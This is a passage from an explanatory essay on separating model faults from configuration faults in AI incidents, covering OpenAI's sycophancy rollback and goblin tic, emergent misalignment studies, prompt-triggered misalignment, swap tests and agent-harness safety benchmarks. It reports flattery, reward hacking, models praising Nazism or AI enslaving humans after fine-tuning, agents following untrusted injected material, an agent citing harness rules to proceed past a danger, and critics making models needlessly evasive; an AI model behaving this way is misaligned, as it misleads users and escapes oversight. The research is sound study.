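Restoring the old weights was the right response to a fault in the new ones, but the old version was not a baseline free of sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a late-March update, called GG internally. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

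The distinction matters for anyone trying to link the April update to harm. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was fully available for only a few days, but some of these conversations had started in March or went on through the summer. Comparing HH only with GG would therefore understate how much fine-tuning had increased flattery over the spring. A checkpoint from before March would be a better baseline.

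### OpenAI's goblin inquiry

OpenAI investigated a stranger and much less harmful habit more thoroughly. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the cause.

Users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider this alarming, and a large percentage increase in a rare word can still mean very few uses.

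With GPT-5.4 the increase was bigger, so staff looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one, Nerdy, produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

At this point the evidence seemed to point to a fault in the prompt. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful, to enjoy the world's strangeness and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the passages OpenAI has published don't mention goblins, and a third of the model's references to goblins came from answers without this prompt.

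OpenAI then examined the rewards. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. If the creature words had not affected the scores, the figure should have been around half. OpenAI does not report how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were, so it is hard to judge how strongly the signal encouraged these words.

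This explained the goblins that appeared under the Nerdy prompt but not those that appeared without it, because OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers given under that prompt. Staff therefore tracked the words during training with and without the prompt, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. This matches the second row of the table above and is good evidence that the training had changed the model's default. It doesn't completely rule out another part of the training as the cause. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would have tested that, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

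#### How reused answers spread the habit

Companies often reuse a model's answers as training examples, sometimes for the next model. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a particular verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often during training.
4. Developers put some of these answers into the example data for further fine-tuning.
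5. The model trained on them produces the tic even more readily.

Suppose, for illustration, that goblins appear in 1 answer in 10,000 and each round of rewards triples the rate. If the next model learns from the first one's answers, it may start at 3 in 10,000 and end at 9. Its training examples would already contain goblins, with no label showing that a reward for one personality put them there.

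OpenAI searched the example data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also came up suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A word search can find candidates, but somebody has to read the answers to decide which are verbal tics.

The search shows that the material for such a loop existed, but not how much of the spread came from reused answers and how much came from the reward changing the default directly. Training one copy of a model with the creature examples and another without them would separate the two effects.

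### Emergent misalignment

The reward for goblins produced more goblins, but fine-tuning can also have effects that don't resemble anything in the training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first made the best-known case public in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

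The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The rate for the fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended or with people's interests.

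Betley and colleagues ran two control experiments. Training on secure code did not cause the effect. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code also did not cause it when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. An assistant that secretly gives a user dangerous code is behaving maliciously, and a model trained on such examples may learn to be malicious as well as to write insecure code.

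They also tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every 10 steps during its training. Insecure code became more common first. The copies trained on insecure and secure code began to differ on the unrelated questions only after about 40 steps. Insecure code kept becoming more common after that, so ending the training early would not have cleanly separated the two effects.

#### Replications and explanations

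Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. Anthropic also found emergent misalignment in models that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. This finding is more relevant to real products because a model can learn reward hacking by accident in ordinary training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) partly replicated it at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, though a reader of their post pointed out that the rates were low on every test but one.

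One explanation is that the base model has already learned villainous characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had strengthened features (patterns in the network's activations) related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened single features in well-behaved models, up to 62% of the answers became misaligned. Adjusting the features in misaligned models brought their rates of misaligned answers close to normal. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features found recurring stories of villains and domination.

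These results fit the persona theory of Marks and colleagues. An experiment by Betley and colleagues also supports the theory. They fine-tuned a base model directly on insecure code, and it became misaligned too, so the effect doesn't depend on the usual training as an assistant.

The remaining question is why training on bad code doesn't teach only bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that being bad in general is a more stable and efficient solution. It also reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that such explanations may not generalise, because they depend on particular datasets and on subjective choices about how to manipulate a model's internals. Being able to turn the behaviour up and down is strong evidence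 that the features matter in the models tested, but it doesn't show that every case works this way.

#### How far the results go

The measured rates depend heavily on the model and the questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and abuse. If r is the share of answers that show a behaviour, their measure of the change is

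Δ = (r after − r before) ÷ (1 − r before)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became bad. The average was highest for Ministral-3-14B, at 0.565, and lowest for Gemma-4-31B (0.079) and Qwen3.8-27B (0.001). Those last two are the newest of the eight models, so newer models may resist the effect better. But the training method adjusted only parts of each network and left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, so that model's low average may be an artefact of the method. Gemma's average was also low, but its value for deception was 0.425. If 60% of its answers to the deception questions were deceptive before fine-tuning, that value would mean 77% were deceptive afterwards.

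Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on the original eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but it did increase discrimination. A company that tested with only those questions would have passed the models. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

Harmless data can raise the rate of misaligned answers too. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after a model was trained on aesthetic preferences. It compares this with the 4% that other researchers found after training on malicious code. A rate of a few percent is therefore poor evidence that the training data contained anything malicious.

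A difference in length between good and bad training answers can make a repair look more durable than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, then trained the model on safe advice. After 40 examples, the model seemed to recover and to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, they could make the model misaligned again. A company that tries to repair a model with a little good data should check that the repair lasts.

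### Faults that appear only with the right prompt

A model can pass a test run without a system prompt and still have the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment, then asked the models the usual questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data. The percentages are shares of misaligned answers.

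| Training | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Write the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Write the answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Write the answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
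| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | "Bored on a fishing trip" instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The ordinary chats helped, especially when they came after the bad data, but the tests without a cue made the models look safer than they were. In one of the original controls, asking for insecure code for teaching had seemed to prevent misalignment. The fourth row shows that in GPT-4.1 this had partly hidden the misalignment. GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment even with a cue.

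Some developers use a system prompt during training to stop bad behaviour from spreading, a method called inoculation prompting. The prompt asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and not with its normal role. The developers then remove the prompt. Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained this way on insecure code behaved well by default, but that prompts such as "You are evil", and even prompts that only mentioned writing code, brought the misalignment back.

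Dubiński and colleagues found that even harmless prompts could trigger misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt that called it malicious and evil. The model later gave misaligned answers when told to be a "direct, honest assistant". It did so especially often under a prompt that told it not to fear offending politically correct people, and to understand the tone of the post and reflect it in the reply.

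That wording nearly matches two of the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code became misaligned when given it, which suggests that those lines wouldn't have corrupted every chatbot and that a model's earlier training matters a great deal. But the test left out the third line and used ordinary questions rather than hostile threads. The result also doesn't show that xAI had trained Grok on anything like insecure code.

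Testers can't rely on wording alone to guess which prompts are dangerous. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models and found that the prompts most likely to revive a suppressed behaviour were those that put the network in a state close to its state during training. Similarity between these states predicted revival better than similarity between the texts. The evidence is only correlational and covers two behaviours, but it suggests that someone with access to the weights could search for risky prompts more efficiently by comparing these states than by reading the prompts.

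### When a product setting becomes part of the weights

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used creature words less often. Judged by that result alone, much of the problem was a configuration failure, because removing a setting reduced it without changing the weights.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the fixes, which were to remove the reward and filter creature words out of the training data, came too late for this model. The habit had begun in an optional style used for 2.5% of answers, but it was now in the model's weights, so switching off a setting could not remove it.

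An investigator who lists only the settings in use when GPT-5.5 launched would therefore miss the origin of the habit. The list of changes also has to include the prompts and rewards used in training, the models whose answers went into the training data, and features the company has since withdrawn. For GPT-5.5, the list has to go back at least to the Nerdy training of earlier models.

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, so users could compare the two versions. Anyone who deleted the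 line while tidying the prompt would probably see the goblins return and might conclude that the edit had caused them.

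## Measuring how much was the model and how much the configuration

If deleting one line from Codex's prompt brings the goblins back, the edit and the weights together explain it. Ablation shows that a part was needed, and comparing checkpoints shows that training changed something, but neither measures how much the model and the configuration each contributed. Investigators can measure this with a swap test, running each of several models under each of several configurations. For Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, such a test could show whether the lines xAI blamed would have had the same effect on another company's model.

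### The swap test

Suppose a company edits the prompt of a bot that runs on model A, and the bot turns abusive. Investigators replay the same conversations on model A and on another model, B, each with the old and the new prompt. The table shows invented results, in abusive replies per 10,000.

| | Old configuration | New configuration | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 120 | 118 |
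| Model B | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The interaction is the part of the effect that appears only when a particular model meets a particular configuration. With r for the failure rate,

interaction = [r(A, new) − r(A, old)] − [r(B, new) − r(B, old)] = 118 − 4 = 114

If the interaction were zero, the new prompt would have added the same number of failures to both models. Here, nearly all the added failures came from A. The two models behaved almost equally well under the old prompt, so comparing them before the edit would have given little reason to prefer B.

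With 10,000 replies in each of the four cells, the interaction has a margin of error of about 22, so chance can't explain it. The small numbers are less certain. Reliably detecting the edit's harm to B takes about 30,000 replies per version, compared with only about 700 for A.

Every combination needs the same conversations, tools, time limits and scoring rule. As in an ablation, the conversations should stop before A's first bad reply, because otherwise the test of B partly measures the effect of A's earlier output.

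Some models can't be tested fairly in some harnesses. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the safety of coding agents but left out GPT models in Claude Code and Claude models in Codex. Each of these harnesses drops the reasoning saved from the other company's models when it resends the conversation, so the model would have lost its earlier reasoning at every step.

### Why the split depends on the comparison

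The model's share of a failure can only be measured from a starting point. Suppose investigators start with model B and the old prompt, which fails once in 10,000 replies, and end with model A and the new prompt, which fails 120 times in 10,000. How much of the increase of 119 they attribute to the model, and how much to the prompt, depends on which they change first.

| Order of the changes | Added by the configuration | Added by the model |
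|---|---|---|
| Configuration, then model | 4 | 115 |
| Model, then configuration | 118 | 1 |
| Average | 61 | 58 |

Whichever part is changed last is also credited with the whole interaction of 114 failures. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over both orders and so splits the interaction equally, attributing 61 of the extra failures to the configuration and 58 to the model.

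Even so, the new prompt triggered the failure. The company's bot ran on A throughout and went from 2 failures to 120 when the prompt changed, so restoring the old prompt would remove 118 of them. The figures of 61 and 58 account for a different gap, between this bot and a bot with another model and the old prompt.

The split also depends on which model the investigators choose for comparison. Suppose they use model C, which fails twice with the old prompt and 110 times with the new one. The same calculation gives 113 to the configuration and 5 to the model. The model's share drops from about half to 4%, though the failed product hasn't changed. A percentage is meaningless unless the investigators name the comparison model. If an update changed both the prompt and the weights, the previous weights are the natural choice. To find out whether any chatbot would have reacted the same way, they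 need to test models from several other companies.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the unit. In the earlier invented example of a bot told to match the tone of hostile threads, the instruction multiplied the odds of abuse by 50 for both models, so there was no interaction in odds. But it raised the rate of abuse by 48 percentage points for one model and 1 point for the other, which is a large interaction in points. Points are better for counting harm, and odds are better for judging whether an instruction affects two models differently. In the present example, the odds rose about sixtyfold for A and fivefold for B, so A responded more strongly in odds too.

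### Swap tests with many models and harnesses

With more than two models, researchers usually compare averages. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the average score y of model m in harness h as

y_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

where μ is the average over all the pairings. The model effect α_m is how far the model's own average lies from μ, and the harness effect β_h is the same for the harness. The interaction γ_mh is whatever remains. Squaring each of these effects and adding the squares up over all pairings gives each one's share of the variation.

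In the invented table above, the configuration accounts for 36% of the variation, the model for 33% and the interaction between them for 31%. Wang and colleagues count the interaction as part of the "harness share", which would be 67% here. Counting it with the model instead would make the model's share 64%. Investigators could therefore correctly report that about two thirds of the variation involved either one, depending on where they count the interaction.

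The paper's own experiment ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness share, including the interaction, was about a quarter, and no harness was best for every model and kind of task. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent answered than in how good its answers were on questions it answered in all five harnesses.

The interaction can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues tested four harnesses on six benchmarks, using four models on four of the benchmarks and three models on the other two. Including some extra conditions, they did 52,168 runs. The table shows the percentage of programming tasks solved on one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench-45.

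| Model | In Codex CLI | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 |

Someone who tested only in Codex CLI would have chosen DeepSeek. Moving to OpenCode lowered DeepSeek's score by about 4 points and raised MiniMax's by 32, an interaction of 36 points.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a run ended normally with a gradable result. On SWE-bench-45, the rate for Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below the rate predicted from the averages for the model and the harness. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, it was 14.4 points above. The deviation averaged 0.1 points over all six benchmarks, so the average alone would make this pairing look unremarkable.

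Even a large gap between harnesses can be hard to explain. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, Kimi scored 70 in OpenCode and only 12 in Codex CLI and Pi CLI. In 40.5% of its Pi CLI runs, the model planned an action in its reasoning and then produced neither the action nor any text. Those runs scored less than 1.3 points below the other Pi CLI runs, so something else must have caused most of the gap.

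These experiments measured success at tasks. They show that interactions are common, but not how often an interaction makes a chatbot abusive.

### *Safety Under Scaffolding*

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran a swap test on measures of safety. It tested six models as they stood in February 2026: Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Four benchmarks covered social bias, belief in common misconceptions, flattery, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the questions in four configurations. The changes in the table are calculated from unrounded rates.

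| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a notepad | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% | −7.3 |

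Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 left out, 2,000 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Even a researcher who controls the whole experiment therefore has to check which model replied.

#### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. When the map-reduce harness split a question, it usually dropped the answer options. In a sample of 150 inputs, 75 contained options before the split, but at most 5 of the sub-questions at any given position did afterward. The final call received the full question again, along with answers the model had worked out without the options.

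To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every sub-question for 200 questions and five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama, which had lost 7.5 points on these questions, recovered none. Missing options therefore seem to explain much of the drop, but not all of it and not in every model. The repaired sub-questions also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

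The drop is relevant to real products, even though few people send a chatbot multiple-choice questions. A harness that loses part of a request can do damage there too, as the lost instruction in the OpenClaw case suggests. But the experiment doesn't establish that the models became less safe in general, because the question format may also affect the scores. In a smaller experiment with five of the models, changing only the format from multiple-choice to open-ended raised the share of answers without flattery from 33.7% to 53.3%. This comparison is imperfect because a program scored the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge scored the open-ended ones.

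*Scaffold Effects on GAIA (2026)*, a study of how harnesses affect ability, describes the scaffold effects in Gringras's results as small once the question format stays constant. This fairly describes the averages. Scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But the results for individual models are much less reassuring.

#### Opposite effects on flattery

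In the flattery benchmark, the model is asked for its opinion after the user has revealed theirs. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model resisted the pressure to agree, so higher is better. Gemini is missing because of the mix-up described above.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
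| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The average change of 0.4 points describes neither Opus nor Llama. The interaction between these two models and the harness is 35.6 points. Llama improved and Opus got worse, but Llama was still slightly more inclined to flatter, so the configuration narrowed the gap between the models without reversing their order.

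Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. When a sub-question mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were flattering, compared with 60.3% when none did. Opus carried such details over in half of its cases and Llama in a quarter, which fits the results. But DeepSeek carried them over most often and lost only 4.2 points. The analysis was also exploratory, and it sorted the cases by sub-questions the models themselves had written, so it can't establish a cause.

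The wording inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to check for bias. The mildest chain changed accuracy on the bias benchmark by less than 4 points for every model. The strictest lowered it by 22.0 points for Mistral and 2.3 for Opus, mostly because the models answered that something could not be determined when the text plainly gave the answer. But telling the models to check for misconceptions improved all six on the misconceptions benchmark. The measured effect of a scaffold is therefore partly the effect of the instructions in it.

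One weakness of the study is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce drop from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main result doesn't depend on Opus. The harnesses were also much simpler than commercial ones, with no web search or long-term memory.

### Large differences between harnesses and between models

Tests with real agent harnesses have found much bigger effects. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary jobs that included some material from an untrusted source, and measured how often that material led the agent to do something unauthorised. Each pairing of model and harness was tested on 128 cases, three times each. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed for the four models tested in all three harnesses.

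| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 | 12.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 14.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 65.4 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 55.2 |

GLM-5.2 failed 4.3 times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and the third harness. A company that chose GLM-5.2 for its Nanobot results and then deployed it in OpenClaw would not have been using the safest model.

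Bai and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the deployed combination rather than the model alone. By the earlier formula, though, the model accounts for 66% of the variation in the table, the harness for 18.5% and the interaction, which here includes chance, for 15.5%. Kimi failed in more than half of its runs in every harness. An AI judge scored the runs and agreed with fixed checks in 89.7% of a sample, so scoring errors could explain a difference of a few points but not a gap of 42.

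*V3AST-Bench* controls better for ability. An incompetent agent may look cautious because it fails to finish a dangerous task. Feng and colleagues therefore paired each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless version and included a risky task only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts. They recorded a failure if any of four attempts at the risky task caused harm, so the percentages below are higher than single-attempt rates would be.

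| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | Not tested | 56.5 | 57.4 |

Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2% of the harmless tasks when run in Codex, but their failure rates on the risky tasks differed by 39.3 percentage points. Since the models ran in the same harness and did equally well on the harmless tasks, most of that gap presumably comes from how the companies trained them to handle risk.

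Changing the harness from Mini-SWE-agent to Codex raised GLM-5.3's failure rate from 28.4% to 77.0%, though the model completed 96.2% of the harmless tasks in both. Feng and colleagues suspect that Codex's instructions to keep going until the job is complete caused the increase. In one run, Kimi-K3 recognised a danger and considered pausing, then cited the harness's rules on working without approval as a reason to proceed, but in another run under the same instructions it stopped. Kimi's overall failure rate was only 4 to 7 percentage points higher in Codex than in other harnesses, so if these instructions are the cause, they affect GLM far more. Running GLM in Codex without them would test this.

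Codex and Claude Code both ran with their approval checks switched off, so the rates don't show what users with the normal safeguards would experience.

### How small averages and large single cases fit together

Across the seven models that ran in all five harnesses in the full V3AST-Bench results, the model accounts for about 92% of the variation, the harness for 1% and the interaction between them for 6%. The model's share is so large partly because the seven range from a very small model, which failed almost everywhere, to some of the strongest available. About three quarters of the variation within models comes from GLM-5.3, whose results changed a great deal between harnesses, while those of most other models changed little.

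In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in ordinary office and programming work. They tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst harness were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. They ran each combination of model, harness and task only once, but a 39.2-point gap across 274 tasks is too large to be chance.

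Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested five models, each in its own company's harness and in a shared one. Four scored 2 to 6 points higher in their own company's harness, while GLM-5.2 scored about 3 points lower. The typical effect in these studies is modest, so a manager can usually expect a change of harness to alter results by a few points.

An average can also hide opposite effects within one benchmark. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the critic in the multi-agent harness lowered the pooled score by only 0.8 points. It raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on bias questions whose text doesn't give the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on those whose text does. Users would probably notice if a chatbot became that evasive about questions it had the information to answer.

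Shares of variance are especially misleading for rare failures. Suppose half of model A's replies in the invented example come from the old prompt and half from the new one. The new prompt makes abuse 60 times as common, yet the choice of prompt explains only about 0.6% of the variance between individual replies. Nearly all replies are fine under either prompt, so most of the variance comes from which few replies happen to go wrong. The 0.5% in *Safety Under Scaffolding* is small for a similar reason. The four average scores in the table imply a share of about 0.4%, even though one configuration made 7 more answers in every 100 unsafe.

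Public failures are also atypical, since people hear about them because they are extreme, and extreme results are more likely when an unusual pairing of model and configuration has gone wrong. A study showing that scaffolds have little effect on average is therefore weak evidence that the configuration didn't cause a particular incident. For the same reason, a dramatic incident doesn't show that prompts usually have such a large effect.

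The largest gap among dozens of pairings is likely to be exaggerated by chance, especially in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks (2026)* reports that changing only the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 0.667 to 0.400, but the test had 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the difference is four tasks. The gaps for GLM in HarnessRisk and V3AST-Bench are based on hundreds of runs and are far too large for chance to explain.

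The only dependable figure for a particular product comes from testing its own model in its own configuration. Gringras reaches the same conclusion and warns against using a single overall safety score to decide whether to release a model. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.879, so results from the four benchmarks couldn't show whether the score was useless or very good.

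### Finding the fault and choosing the repair

A swap test shows how much each part contributed to a difference, but somebody has to read the logs to find out what went wrong inside a run and what to change. *Model or Harness*, a taxonomy of agent failures, provides labels for what they find. It assigns each of its 41 types of failure to a link between two components, such as the model and the harness, or the harness and a tool. Other components include the user, the memory and the agent's environment.

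Each type also has a "fault side", which marks what needs repair. A fault on the model's side is a target for further fine-tuning, and one on the harness's side calls for a change to the scaffold or its tools. If the fault is in the environment or the grader, the test needs repair. Suppose an agent writes a valid command and the harness garbles it before running it. The failure is in the link between model and harness, and the fault is on the harness's side. If the agent had written an invalid command, the failure would be in the same link, but the fault would be on the model's side.

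Such a scheme is useful only if different people would apply the same labels. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Four AI models labelled failures with the taxonomy, and the best reached κ = 0.76 against human labels. In *Pairing Matters (2026)*, reviewers sorted 1,100 failed runs of coding agents into only five types and agreed on 784, which gives a κ of 0.600. So 0.76 is a good result for a scheme with 41 types, although the two studies used different material.

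Reviewers agree more when the question is easier. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang asked whether a failure was the coding agent's own or came from a defective task, such as one with an ambiguous description or an unreliable test. Human reviewers agreed with one another at κ = 0.929, and the best automated judge, which could run code to check its ideas, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to attribute failures to the task, producing plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the root cause. A company that uses a weak model to sort its agent's failures could therefore fix its tests when the fault is in the agent.

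Two judges who read the same log can also agree on the wrong cause, because the log doesn't record what would have happened with a different model or configuration. It is best to treat a label such as "harness fault" as a prediction that a certain repair will lower the failure rate. Investigators can test that prediction by making the repair and replaying the failed runs.

#### When the best repair is not at the cause

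*Finding the Right Fit (2026)* describes a case in which the model made the mistake, but the harness determined whether it could recover. The model had to edit an image with GIMP and wrote a script without the command that closes the program, so GIMP waited indefinitely for more input. The openJiuwen harness stopped the command after a time limit and reported to the model that the command had hung. The model then fixed its script and finished the job in 11 minutes. The PI harness had no such limit, so the same mistake left the model waiting without feedback.

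The model made the error in both runs. A swap test between the two harnesses would still assign the whole difference to the harness, because the model was the same. Training the model to close GIMP properly would remove the cause but fix only one kind of mistake. A time limit on every command is quick to add and also catches other commands that hang, including ones nobody has anticipated.

Some failures can sensibly be repaired in more than one place. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries? (2026)* classifies 20 ways agents working for different parties fail to cooperate, and lists the suggested repair separately from what broke. In one, an agent never contacts a counterpart who has the material it needs. The paper suggests repairing either the model or the harness. An engineer could train the model to ask, or build a harness that reminds it to.

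Fixing a problem somewhere other than its cause leaves the cause in place, as with Codex's line about goblins. A time limit in one harness does nothing for the same model in another harness. Engineers who choose such a fix should record the underlying fault and keep a test for it, so that nobody later removes the safeguard because the problem seems to have gone away.

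## Judging the company's explanation and deciding who is responsible

People who ask whose fault a failure was are usually asking three questions at once: what caused the output, where the repair belongs, and who has to answer for the harm. These can have different answers. If a model forgets to close a program, an engineer may add a time limit to the harness, which puts the repair in the harness even though the cause is in the model. Responsibility for the damage can lie with neither.

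Suppose a hotel chain builds a booking assistant on a model it rents from a developer. The developer fine-tunes the model again, the new version agrees with customers more readily, and the assistant starts promising refunds the hotel doesn't offer. The fine-tuning caused the failure, but the quickest reliable repair is to have the hotel's harness check every promised refund against the booking rules before the reply goes out. A guest who relied on the promise will claim the money from the hotel, which may be able to recover it from the developer if their contract allows.

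Companies' public explanations mostly deal with the cause, but readers can easily mistake them for an answer to the other two questions. When xAI called Grok's July 2025 fault independent of the underlying language model, it was making a claim about the cause. Even if the claim is true, xAI is still responsible for the posts, because it built the model and ran the bot.

### Checking the company's account

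Five questions cover most of what an outsider needs to know about an explanation:

1. Does the company name the change, ideally with the exact text or code?
2. Does it give times for the start and the end?
3. Does it show an ablation, with the number of replies and the failure rates?
4. Does it list what it ruled out, and how?
5. Can outsiders repeat the test?

The table applies them to xAI's explanations of Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025 and its antisemitic posts in July 2025, OpenAI's longer account of GPT-4o's flattery, and Anthropic's report on Claude Code.

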